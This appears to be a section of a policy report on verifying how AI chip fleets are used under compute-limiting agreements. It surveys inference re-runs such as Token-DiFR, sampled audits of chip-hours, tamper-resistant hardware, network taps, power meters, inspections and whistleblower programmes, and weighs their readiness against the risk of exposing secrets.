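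Karvonen and colleagues, who developed a competing method, criticise TOPLOC for using one threshold for all models and report that it misses small changes such as quantisation (storing the parameters with fewer bits). They also object that comparing internal values can't show how the text was produced, because a provider could write any text it liked, run it through the right model and obtain valid values.

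Their own main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. In a common way of sampling, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. A seed determines the noise, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce it:

1. The two sides fix the model, number format, settings and seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the complete answer through its own copy in one pass. This often runs three to five times as fast as generating the answer.
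3. For each token, the verifier subtracts the total of the provider's token from the highest total. The gap is zero if both would have picked the same token.
4. It caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens per configuration. They scored detection in the range where the test falsely flags at most 1% of honest batches, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being guessing. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 for 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens. Lower-precision storage of data from ongoing conversations was harder to detect, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The provider does no extra computation and only has to keep the seed and the text.

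Quantisation can free chips in the example fleet. At four bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model that needed two H100s takes up 35 GB and fits on one. An operator could declare the unquantised version, serve the quantised one, and use the freed chips for training.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the model's internal values with a random projection. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than earlier methods. In the hardest comparison, where the two sides used different chips, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy TOPLOC reached with 32. But like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

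The accuracy of both methods depends on how much honest systems vary. One common software library produced differences as large as those from the lower-precision conversation data, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main group of honest systems. Even without that library, Token-DiFR couldn't reliably detect the smallest changes in the 30-billion-parameter model when the honest group included different types of chip. When both sides used the same hardware and software, it detected all the changes within a few thousand tokens. A verifier would therefore want to specify the operator's inference software and keep machines that match the operator's.

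The random numbers have to match as well. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example from Ollama, a program for running models. If only one token remains after filtering, Ollama picks it without drawing a random number. If the verifier's software draws one anyway, its later random numbers would no longer match Ollama's.

Newer work tries to remove the variation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens at normal speed, checks them with a calculation that always gives the same result, and goes back if the two disagree. *MarginGate* (2026) checks only the steps where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. Those made up 18.56% of steps for an 8-billion-parameter model and 15.05% for a 14-billion-parameter one, though only when the software always picked the most likely token. If an operator used such a system, a verifier with matching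 hardware and software could require identical text, and most false alarms would disappear.

Cryptographic proofs would let the verifier skip the re-run, but they are currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 1,800 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

### Adding up the chip-hours

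Re-running a job can check the receipt an operator provides for it, but cannot show what chips did during hours without receipts. Suppose the example operator serves customers on 13,184 chips, trains on 3,200 more, and provides honest receipts only for the answers it serves. Every re-run would match, but the verifier would learn nothing about the 3,200 training chips.

The receipts therefore have to cover the fleet's entire capacity. Over 90 days, 16,384 chips provide 35.4 million chip-hours, and the operator must assign each of them to a workload, idle time or repairs. This is compute accounting in Baker and colleagues' sense. Others have used the term only for estimating how much computation a customer consumed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of that simpler kind, in which cloud companies calculate each customer's operations from allocation logs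 and billing records. Such an audit would miss any hours the company kept out of its records.

One of Baker and colleagues' methods converts declared work into chip time:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

If the verifier assumes 40% utilisation but the operator achieves 50%, declared work that appears to fill the whole period leaves a fifth of the hours free for the hidden run. The verifier can guard against this by assuming 50%, but then an honest operator that achieves only 40% can't account for a fifth of its hours.

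Baker and colleagues accept this trade-off and suggest that the verifier help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency. The problem is large because, by their account, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. The verifier could narrow the range by running the declared service on matching machines.

Power measurements can supply a separate estimate, but they too need re-runs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a trusted power meter could miss on an A100. With no other information, the hidden work could reach 116% of what the chip could do in its declared number format. It can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. With the strictest set of extra conditions, which include re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. If that figure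 held for the example fleet, the operator could still hide about 7.5 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, or three quarters of a run at the EU threshold. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm.

### Receipts that the operator can't withhold

If the chips sign the receipts themselves, an operator could still run a job and delete its receipt. Baker and colleagues describe four ways to expose this:

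- The chip keeps a protected count of the receipts it has issued, so the verifier notices a missing one.
- The chip stores the receipts in memory and stays powered on, and trusted software proves that it never restarted.
- Each receipt includes the computing time it covers, so the total falls short if one is missing.
- The chip slows down unless it regularly gets confirmation that somebody has received its receipts.

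All four need trusted software on the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose using separate hardware for this job instead. Their design, FlexHEG, places one or more AI chips in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". All data and instructions to and from the AI chips pass through this processor, which can also read some of the chips' internal state. Its hardware and software would be open source, so anyone could inspect the design.

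If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign anything. The owner could also configure it to destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The processor could require a firmware update at set intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if none arrives.

FlexHEG receipts could be detailed and private. Each processor would sign claims about its own chip's work, and the processors would combine these into a general statement, for example that training a model took fewer than some number of operations. The verifier would see only that statement. Petrie and colleagues also envisage a claim that no model above a threshold has ever been trained on a given set of devices. The example operator could use such a claim to support its declaration if the set included all its chips.

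FlexHEG was a proposal when researchers published it in April 2025, in a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. They were confident that some version was feasible but expected early versions to compromise on security and handle only simpler rules. The hardest requirement is an enclosure that can withstand tampering by a state. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's activity, and attested firmware to monitor it, still did not exist.

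### Repeated work, idle time, failures and other programs

Some entries in the account are difficult to check by re-running anything.

An operator can inflate its declared work by submitting the same job several times, and every copy would pass a re-run because the answer is correct. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier look for near-identical receipts and allow only a few, since an efficient service would store a common answer and reuse it. They also warn that an operator could build models so that a shortcut can predict their output, though checking intermediate values helps against this. The trick they consider hardest to counter is padding a program with calculations that the operator declares but never performs.

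Idle chips produce no output, so a verifier with only receipts couldn't disprove an operator's claim that 3,200 chips were switched on but unused for the whole period. The claim is easier to test during the period, for example with a memory probe of the kind Monfared and colleagues designed. The operator should therefore declare idle time in advance or as it happens, not 90 days later.

Failures raise a similar problem, because a job that crashes after six hours has used the chips but may leave no result to compare. If the operator saved checkpoints or finished answers, the verifier can re-run the work up to the last one. If a chip broke, an inspector can examine it and compare its serial number with the repair record. Some hours will remain unexplained in any large fleet, so the verifier needs to set an allowance. At 40% utilisation, 1% of the example fleet's hours is about 5 × 10^23 operations,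 or 5% of a run at the EU threshold, so an allowance of 20% would be enough to hide the whole run.

A verifier can sometimes check non-AI work, such as a physics simulation, in the same way. The operator saves the state of the simulation at intervals, and the verifier re-runs a few of the stretches between them. Where that isn't possible, Baker and colleagues suggest moving the work to chips that aren't specialised for AI, having the verifier examine the code, or disclosing the work if it isn't sensitive. They also recommend asking whether a claim makes sense for the organisation. For example, a verifier should question an AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulation.

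### Auditing the example fleet

With receipts for all 35.4 million chip-hours, the verifier can audit a random sample:

1. At the end of each day, the operator sends the verifier a hash that commits it to all of that day's receipts.
2. After the period, the verifier picks chip-hours at random from its own list of chips.
3. The operator loads the matching inputs, outputs, models and seeds into a trusted cluster.
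4. The verifier re-runs the work and compares the results.

If a share q of the chip-hours carries a false declaration and every re-run of such an hour exposes it, a sample of n hours contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n.

The hidden run takes up about a fifth of the chip-hours. With 20 samples, the verifier would find at least one false declaration with probability 1 − 0.8^20, or 98.8%. Smaller violations take more work:

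| Share of chip-hours misdeclared | Operations hidden, at 40% utilisation | Chance of detection with 20 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 98.8% | 14 |
| 5% | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 5.1 × 10^23 | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5.1 × 10^22 | 2% | 2,995 |

A single server with eight H100s could repeat even 299 chip-hours of work in about 37 hours, or less where it can process complete answers in one pass. The number of samples needed depends on the share of declarations that are false and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so a fleet ten times as large would need no more.

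These probabilities hold only if the verifier has a complete list of the operator's chips. If the operator has another 3,200 H100s that the verifier doesn't know about, the verifier can't sample them and will miss any violation on them, no matter how many samples it takes from the listed chips.

The verifier must also select the hours after the operator has committed to its receipts. An operator that knew the 20 hours in advance could prepare honest receipts for them and invent the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier hash and time-stamp all traffic in and out of the data centre, so that the commitment doesn't rely on the operator's own records. The operator would later have to match its declared work to that traffic.

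Finally, the re-run has to reliably expose a false declaration. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the hidden run with 20 samples falls from 98.8% to 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and the verifier needs 598 samples instead of 299 to detect a 1% violation with 95% confidence. False alarms matter just as much. If 1% of honest re-runs fail, an honest fleet has a 95% chance of at least one failure among 299 samples. A single failure therefore doesn't prove that a declaration is false, and the verifier should test more of the text from the same hour. Token-DiFR needs at most a few thousand tokens to detect most deviations, and a busy chip generates far more than that in an hour. More text won't help if the failure comes from a lasting difference between the two sides' software.

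A re-run would expose an operator that submitted invented answers, or answers from a smaller model, for the training hours. But an operator could instead divide the real work of its 13,184 inference chips among receipts for all 16,384 chips. Every re-run would then match, because each receipt would contain genuine answers from the declared model. The receipts would misstate only the time, since each declared hour would contain about 48 minutes of work.

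Taking more samples doesn't help in this case, because all the receipts look alike. The verifier would have to know how much work a chip can do in an hour, with an error of less than 20%, and how much of the gap is due to periods of low customer demand. Shavit's snapshots would be more useful, because they record what was in a particular chip's memory at a particular moment. The 3,200 training chips would hold an undeclared model, no matter how the receipts accounted for their hours.

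## Evidence from outside the chip

Shavit's snapshots are useful only if the verifier trusts the firmware that takes them. A verifier who trusts neither the chips nor the operator's records can use evidence from the cables between the chips, the power they draw, the building that houses them, and the people who run them.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the possible methods into six layers. To count as a layer, a set of methods must be enough on its own to establish whether declared work took place as declared, whether it follows the rules, whether it accounts for all use of the known data centres, and whether hidden data centres exist.

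| Layer | What the verifier relies on | Readiness in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs and signs traces of its own work | Fullest view of the work, but severe security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
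| Analog sensors | Meters help estimate total use, and trusted chips re-run declared work | Can be added to existing chips, but needs new sensors, trusted clusters and better analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Ready to set up, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Employees' answers reveal violations | Simple and used elsewhere, but fails if accomplices lie well |
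| National intelligence | States spy, hack and intercept communications | Already in use and needs no consent, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

One layer can catch violations that another misses. If an operator makes its chips sign false records, a tap or a power meter may still pick up activity that the records don't explain. A tap between servers misses traffic inside each server, but re-running the declared work can partly make up for this. To fool all the equipment, the operator needs engineers to find weaknesses, technicians to tamper with machines, and perhaps staff at a chip factory. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip design, because it goes through several approvals and physical tests. Any of those employees could report the change. If a small, loyal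 group keeps the secret, the technical layers can still detect the violation.

Extra layers of verification help most where the regime is weakest. Suppose a verifier would detect a hidden run on declared chips 99% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time. A state that wants to cheat will build the data centre, so the regime will catch it only about 30% of the time.

Research funding was still small when Baker and colleagues wrote. They list $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG-type devices in 2024 and a further $2–10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

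### Where a network tap sits

A network tap copies the data passing through a connection without interrupting it. Baker and colleagues consider two places for one:

- *Next to the chip.* A tap on NVLink or on the chip's memory connection would see nearly everything. But these connections carry terabytes per second, NVLink is proprietary, and the memory sits in the same package as the chip. Engineers would have to redesign or modify some of the most advanced hardware in the server.
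- *Between servers or racks.* Network cards and switches carry around 100 GB per second and follow more open standards. A tap here is easier to install but sees less.

Even the slower traffic is too much to store in full. At 100 GB per second, one tap would produce about 780,000 terabytes over the 90-day period. The tap therefore has to record random samples, or reduce the traffic to hashes as it passes.

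Baker and colleagues outline how a verifier could use the samples:

1. The verifier installs tamper-evident taps on every link at the chosen level, and the operator confirms that they contain no spying equipment.
2. The taps record random samples of the traffic, including the kernels sent to the chips.
3. On a trusted cluster, the verifier re-runs some of the kernels to confirm that the chip's instructions do what the manufacturer claims.
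4. The verifier checks that the recorded traffic fits the declared program and no other.

They call the last step an unsolved problem. Confidential computing makes that step harder because it can encrypt traffic between chips. The operator would have to release the keys inside the trusted cluster, or run without confidential mode and lose the evidence that depends on it. The verifier also has to rule out hidden cables and radio links, since a tap records only the connection it is attached to.

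### What traffic says about job membership

Suppose the hidden run in the example trains a model with 100 billion parameters, and that its 3,200 chips form 100 groups of 32, each with a complete copy of the model. After every step, the groups average their gradients, which are the calculated changes to the parameters. The gradients take up 200 GB at two bytes per parameter. In a common averaging method, each group sends about twice that amount, or 400 GB. If each step covers 4 million tokens, the calculation takes

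6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^6 / (3,200 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.9 seconds.

Each group therefore sends roughly 200 GB per second. If its four servers were instead each answering customers at 10,000 tokens per second, the group would send about 160 KB of text per second, around a million times less. A tap that recorded only the volume and destination of the traffic would show that the 100 groups belonged to one job, regardless of the scheduler's records.

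Inference can also produce heavy traffic. Some services process prompts on one server and generate answers on another, so they move large amounts of conversation data between the two. If each tapped group is large enough to contain both servers, this traffic stays inside the group, and mainly requests, answers and occasional model files pass through the tap.

Taps could also help detect reinforcement learning. The chips that only generate text exchange too little data to stand out by volume, but they download new model versions. A tap that hashed those downloads would commit the operator to their contents, and the operator would later have to explain a series of large files that match no declared model. A tap can't show whether the operator later trained on answers it had served to customers.

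### A version that neither side has to trust

Two rival states would not accept each other's monitoring equipment on faith, and waiting for a chip that both trust could take many years. They could instead combine equipment that each side trusts separately:

1. A passive splitter copies the light in the optical fibre that connects a group of chips to the outside. It contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it.
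2. The verifier's device hashes the copied traffic and sends only the hashes out of the building. A second splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the device leaks nothing else.
3. The operator stores the original traffic.
4. The verifier later picks time intervals at random. The operator loads the matching traffic into an isolated room in its own data centre, and the hashes confirm that it is unaltered.
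5. Each side re-runs the declared work on its own hardware and compares the result with the traffic. Only a short result that both sets of hardware agree on leaves the room.

The aim is a system that engineers could add to existing data centres within months. It relies on the operator wanting to avoid discovery, because an operator willing to break the agreement openly could cut the cables. An operator that wants to stay hidden has to evade every random check, since failing one would expose it.

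The most practical objection is that the verifier must re-run the work exactly, which is difficult. If results vary even slightly between runs, the verifier can't explain every bit of the traffic, and the operator could hide information in the differences. Exact repetition requires every component, from the mathematical libraries to the network software, to behave identically each time, and any update can break it. Some inference systems can already achieve this, but it is much harder for training. Honest operators would bear the expense too, so all operators would have a reason to move work to unmonitored chips. The objection is weaker for an operator that declares only inference.

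A second difficulty is deciding what a mismatch means. If honest systems often fail the check, an operator can cheat at a similar rate and blame the software. Random hardware faults would be a poor excuse, because Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. At that rate, the example fleet's 35.4 million chip-hours would contain about one error. Even if each accelerator counted as dozens of memory devices, an audit of 299 chip-hours would almost never find an error. Software differences are a more plausible excuse, so the two sides would need to measure how often these differences occur before the agreement starts, and settle how to investigate a mismatch.

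If a training run spans two data centres, the data leaving one should match the data entering the other, but the volume is large and the cable between them is hard to guard. The system also covers only chips in monitored buildings.

Some of this precision may be unnecessary at first. For cloud tenants, a government could start with Seferis and Fist's "potentially training" label, which is enough to trigger an inspection, and add exact checks later.

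### Slow links between groups of chips

A verifier could also require hardware that makes large exchanges of gradients impractical. Ansari describes a proposal that originated in a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. It would keep communication between chips below 1 GB per second outside a pre-authorised group, called a pod. This limit would hardly affect an inference service if each pod could hold a whole model.

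The effect on the hidden run depends on whether the 32 chips in a pod share one gigabyte per second of bandwidth or each chip gets that much. In the table, the chips are assumed to wait while the pods exchange data.

| | Pod shares 1 GB/s | Each chip has 1 GB/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to exchange the gradients once | 400 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Share of time spent training, with an exchange after every step | 0.5% | 13% |
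| Share of time spent training, with an exchange every 500 steps | 70% | 99% |

The stricter version would stop conventional training on this fleet. But methods like DiLoCo, which exchange updates only once every several hundred steps, would remove most of the delay. These methods reduce quality, and based on Epoch AI's estimate of that loss, training across 100 pods takes about 2.5 times the computation. Under the stricter limit, the hidden run would therefore take about ten months on 3,200 chips, well beyond the reporting period. Using the whole fleet of 512 pods would take about 3.4 times the computation, but the operator could match the run in about 85 days.

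Nobody has shown that these methods work as well for the largest models. Ansari reports that startups have pre-trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The machines training one of those models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. He also cites Ramiah and colleagues' warning that the long-term value of network limits is "increasingly questionable". These limits are even less effective against reinforcement learning, since INTELLECT-2's text-generating machines worked over the public internet.

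Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing. Such a limit is probably most useful when combined with taps, because an operator that has to slow its exchanges to once every few minutes produces large, regular bursts that a tap can detect.

### Facility power meters

A few standard electricity meters can measure a whole data centre's power use. To measure each chip separately, engineers might have to insert a sensor between every chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues expect that this would require changing the server's design.

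Even the coarse measurement can reveal undeclared chips. At 700 watts each, the example fleet's 16,384 H100s draw up to 11.5 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Another 3,200 hidden on site would add about 2.2 megawatts. A verifier can also use the meter to check a claim that 3,200 declared chips were idle, because idle chips would draw about 0.4 megawatts instead of 2.2.

A verifier who meters the whole building has to subtract the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, and each estimate adds some error. The operator could also bring in unmetered power through a hidden cable or from a generator, so somebody has to inspect the building. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a trusted meter on the chip itself when they set limits on how much work could be hidden, so an operator could probably hide more from a building meter.

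A power meter reveals less than a network tap, but it still shows when the operator is busy and how quickly they can bring more chips into use.

### Counting chips and inspecting buildings

An inspector can confirm that declared chips are present, but the operator's own list won't include hidden ones. A list of every chip the manufacturer sold to the operator would be more useful. Suppose the operator bought 19,584 H100s, declared 16,384, and moved the other 3,200 to a secret site. If the inspector picks 13 serial numbers at random from the sales list and asks to see those chips, there is a 90% chance that at least one will be missing from the declared site.

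This method, which Baker and colleagues call verifying the chain of custody, follows chips from the factory until they are destroyed. They note that chips already in circulation are a problem because nobody tracked them from the start. Smuggled chips may also be registered to a different owner. Ansari considers a registry practical partly because fewer than two dozen factories made the more advanced chips in 2023.

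Baker and colleagues borrow several other practices from nuclear inspections:

- Inspectors visit during construction and compare the building with its plans, to make sure that it has no hidden rooms.
- Tamper-evident cameras record whether anyone moves chips or interferes with monitoring equipment.
- The operator's staff accompany the inspectors, who read the monitoring devices on site instead of receiving the data remotely.

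These practices show how many chips a building contains and whether someone has moved them, but very little about what the chips did between visits. Inspectors may also learn about the cooling, the layout and how the operator connects its chips, even if they never see a program.

Satellite and infrared images can help find undeclared data centres. An operator could hide one underground or underwater, but would then need specialist contractors, whose employees might report the project. Many small sites are harder to find from above.

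### Asking the people who run the chips

Large AI projects involve many people who might report a hidden run. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts exclude many staff at suppliers and data centres. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden run has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The verifier would have an 18% chance of hearing about it if ten people knew, 64% if 50 knew, and more than 99.9% if 500 knew. The real chances could be much lower, because an operator can tell few people and choose them for their loyalty.

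A state may also watch its employees or block their messages. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular private visits:

1. The operator sends all relevant employees, not just volunteers, to an office that the verifier secures.
2. Each visit lasts equally long, so that the operator can't identify a whistleblower by the time spent inside.
3. The employee reads the parts of the operator's declaration that concern their own work. Representatives of both sides are present, but neither can see the screen.
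4. The verifier receives a hash of the document, which shows that the employee read the same declaration that the verifier has on file.
5. The employee can tell the verifier privately whether the declaration is false.

An engineer who worked on the 3,200 hidden chips would immediately see that the inference-only declaration was wrong, but a technician who only replaced broken parts might not notice.

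Financial rewards can encourage reports. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, and paid about $600 million in 2023. Rewards can also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for claims the verifier can confirm independently.

Interviews might catch people who don't intend to reveal anything. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors for this purpose, because governments could abuse them. To protect trade secrets, the two sides could agree on the questions in advance, and the operator could ask employees afterwards whether the verifier asked any others.

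National intelligence agencies don't need the operator's permission to gather evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them rather than through its own work. A state without a strong intelligence service would have to rely on another state's findings, which it might be unable to check. All three personnel layers could weaken if AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people would know about a violation.

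### How ready the methods are

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms. "Near-term" means that a method needs engineering but no basic research, and "speculative" means that nobody has a clear plan for building it. These ratings bear most directly on the example:

| Method | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' records | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
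| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Telling training from other work | Currently deployable with cooperative users, near-term against evasion |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Network limits | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it |
| Attestation of the work itself | Requires research and development |
| Metering of operations on the chip | Requires research and development |

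In later experiments by Rahman and Tajdari, detection of disguised training fell as low as 43%, which suggests that "near-term" may be optimistic for classifiers facing a determined operator. Ansari also wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work on several GPUs at once, but Asad and Grunseid later trained models on eight in confidential mode. This removes only one obstacle to attesting the work and doesn't identify what the work is.

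Ansari points out that the mechanisms that treaties need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop metering on the chip, and another four years before enough chips have it. If the work had started in April 2026, widespread use would come between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, a verifier would have to rely mainly on methods that work with existing chips.

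### More assurance, fewer secrets

Taps, meters and inspectors all collect information that a rival could use for other purposes. *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article in War on the Rocks, compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. On-site inspections were necessary because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections also offered opportunities for espionage. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty signed later in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

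The article applies the comparison to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, a monitor might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts would show how fast the declaring country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. Missile silos are less of a problem because they are easy to recognise and separate from civilian industry, whereas one cluster of chips may serve both a chatbot company and an intelligence agency.

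Better analysis doesn't necessarily ease the conflict. An AI system that finds hidden training in records can also use them to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if it combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and publications. The monitored state also has to consider what future systems could learn from records the verifier keeps. If it releases less in response, opponents of the agreement in the other country can point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more inspections.

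The article's proposed design requirement is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side confirm what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. According to the article, whether this can work against a state remains conjecture.

Baker and colleagues offer the most developed reply. They propose that both sides jointly design simple monitoring devices, publish the designs, and take apart a random sample to check that nobody has added anything. The detailed analysis would run in a trusted cluster, where the verifier secures the machines and the operator controls what leaves it. If the cluster released only a pass or fail each day, the verifier would receive at most 90 bits over the reporting period, far too few to carry a stolen model. Those bits could still be sensitive, for example if they showed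 whether a large training run was under way.

The designers of a fixed test have to anticipate every trick. Human auditors can follow up on something suspicious, but they remember what they see. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually combine the advantages of both, since an AI auditor can adapt its questions and the operator can have the AI's memory erased afterwards. In 2025 they thought it was unclear when such systems would be reliable enough. The two sides would also have to decide how much of the auditor's method to publish, because an operator that can study the tests can check them for spying but can also practise passing them.
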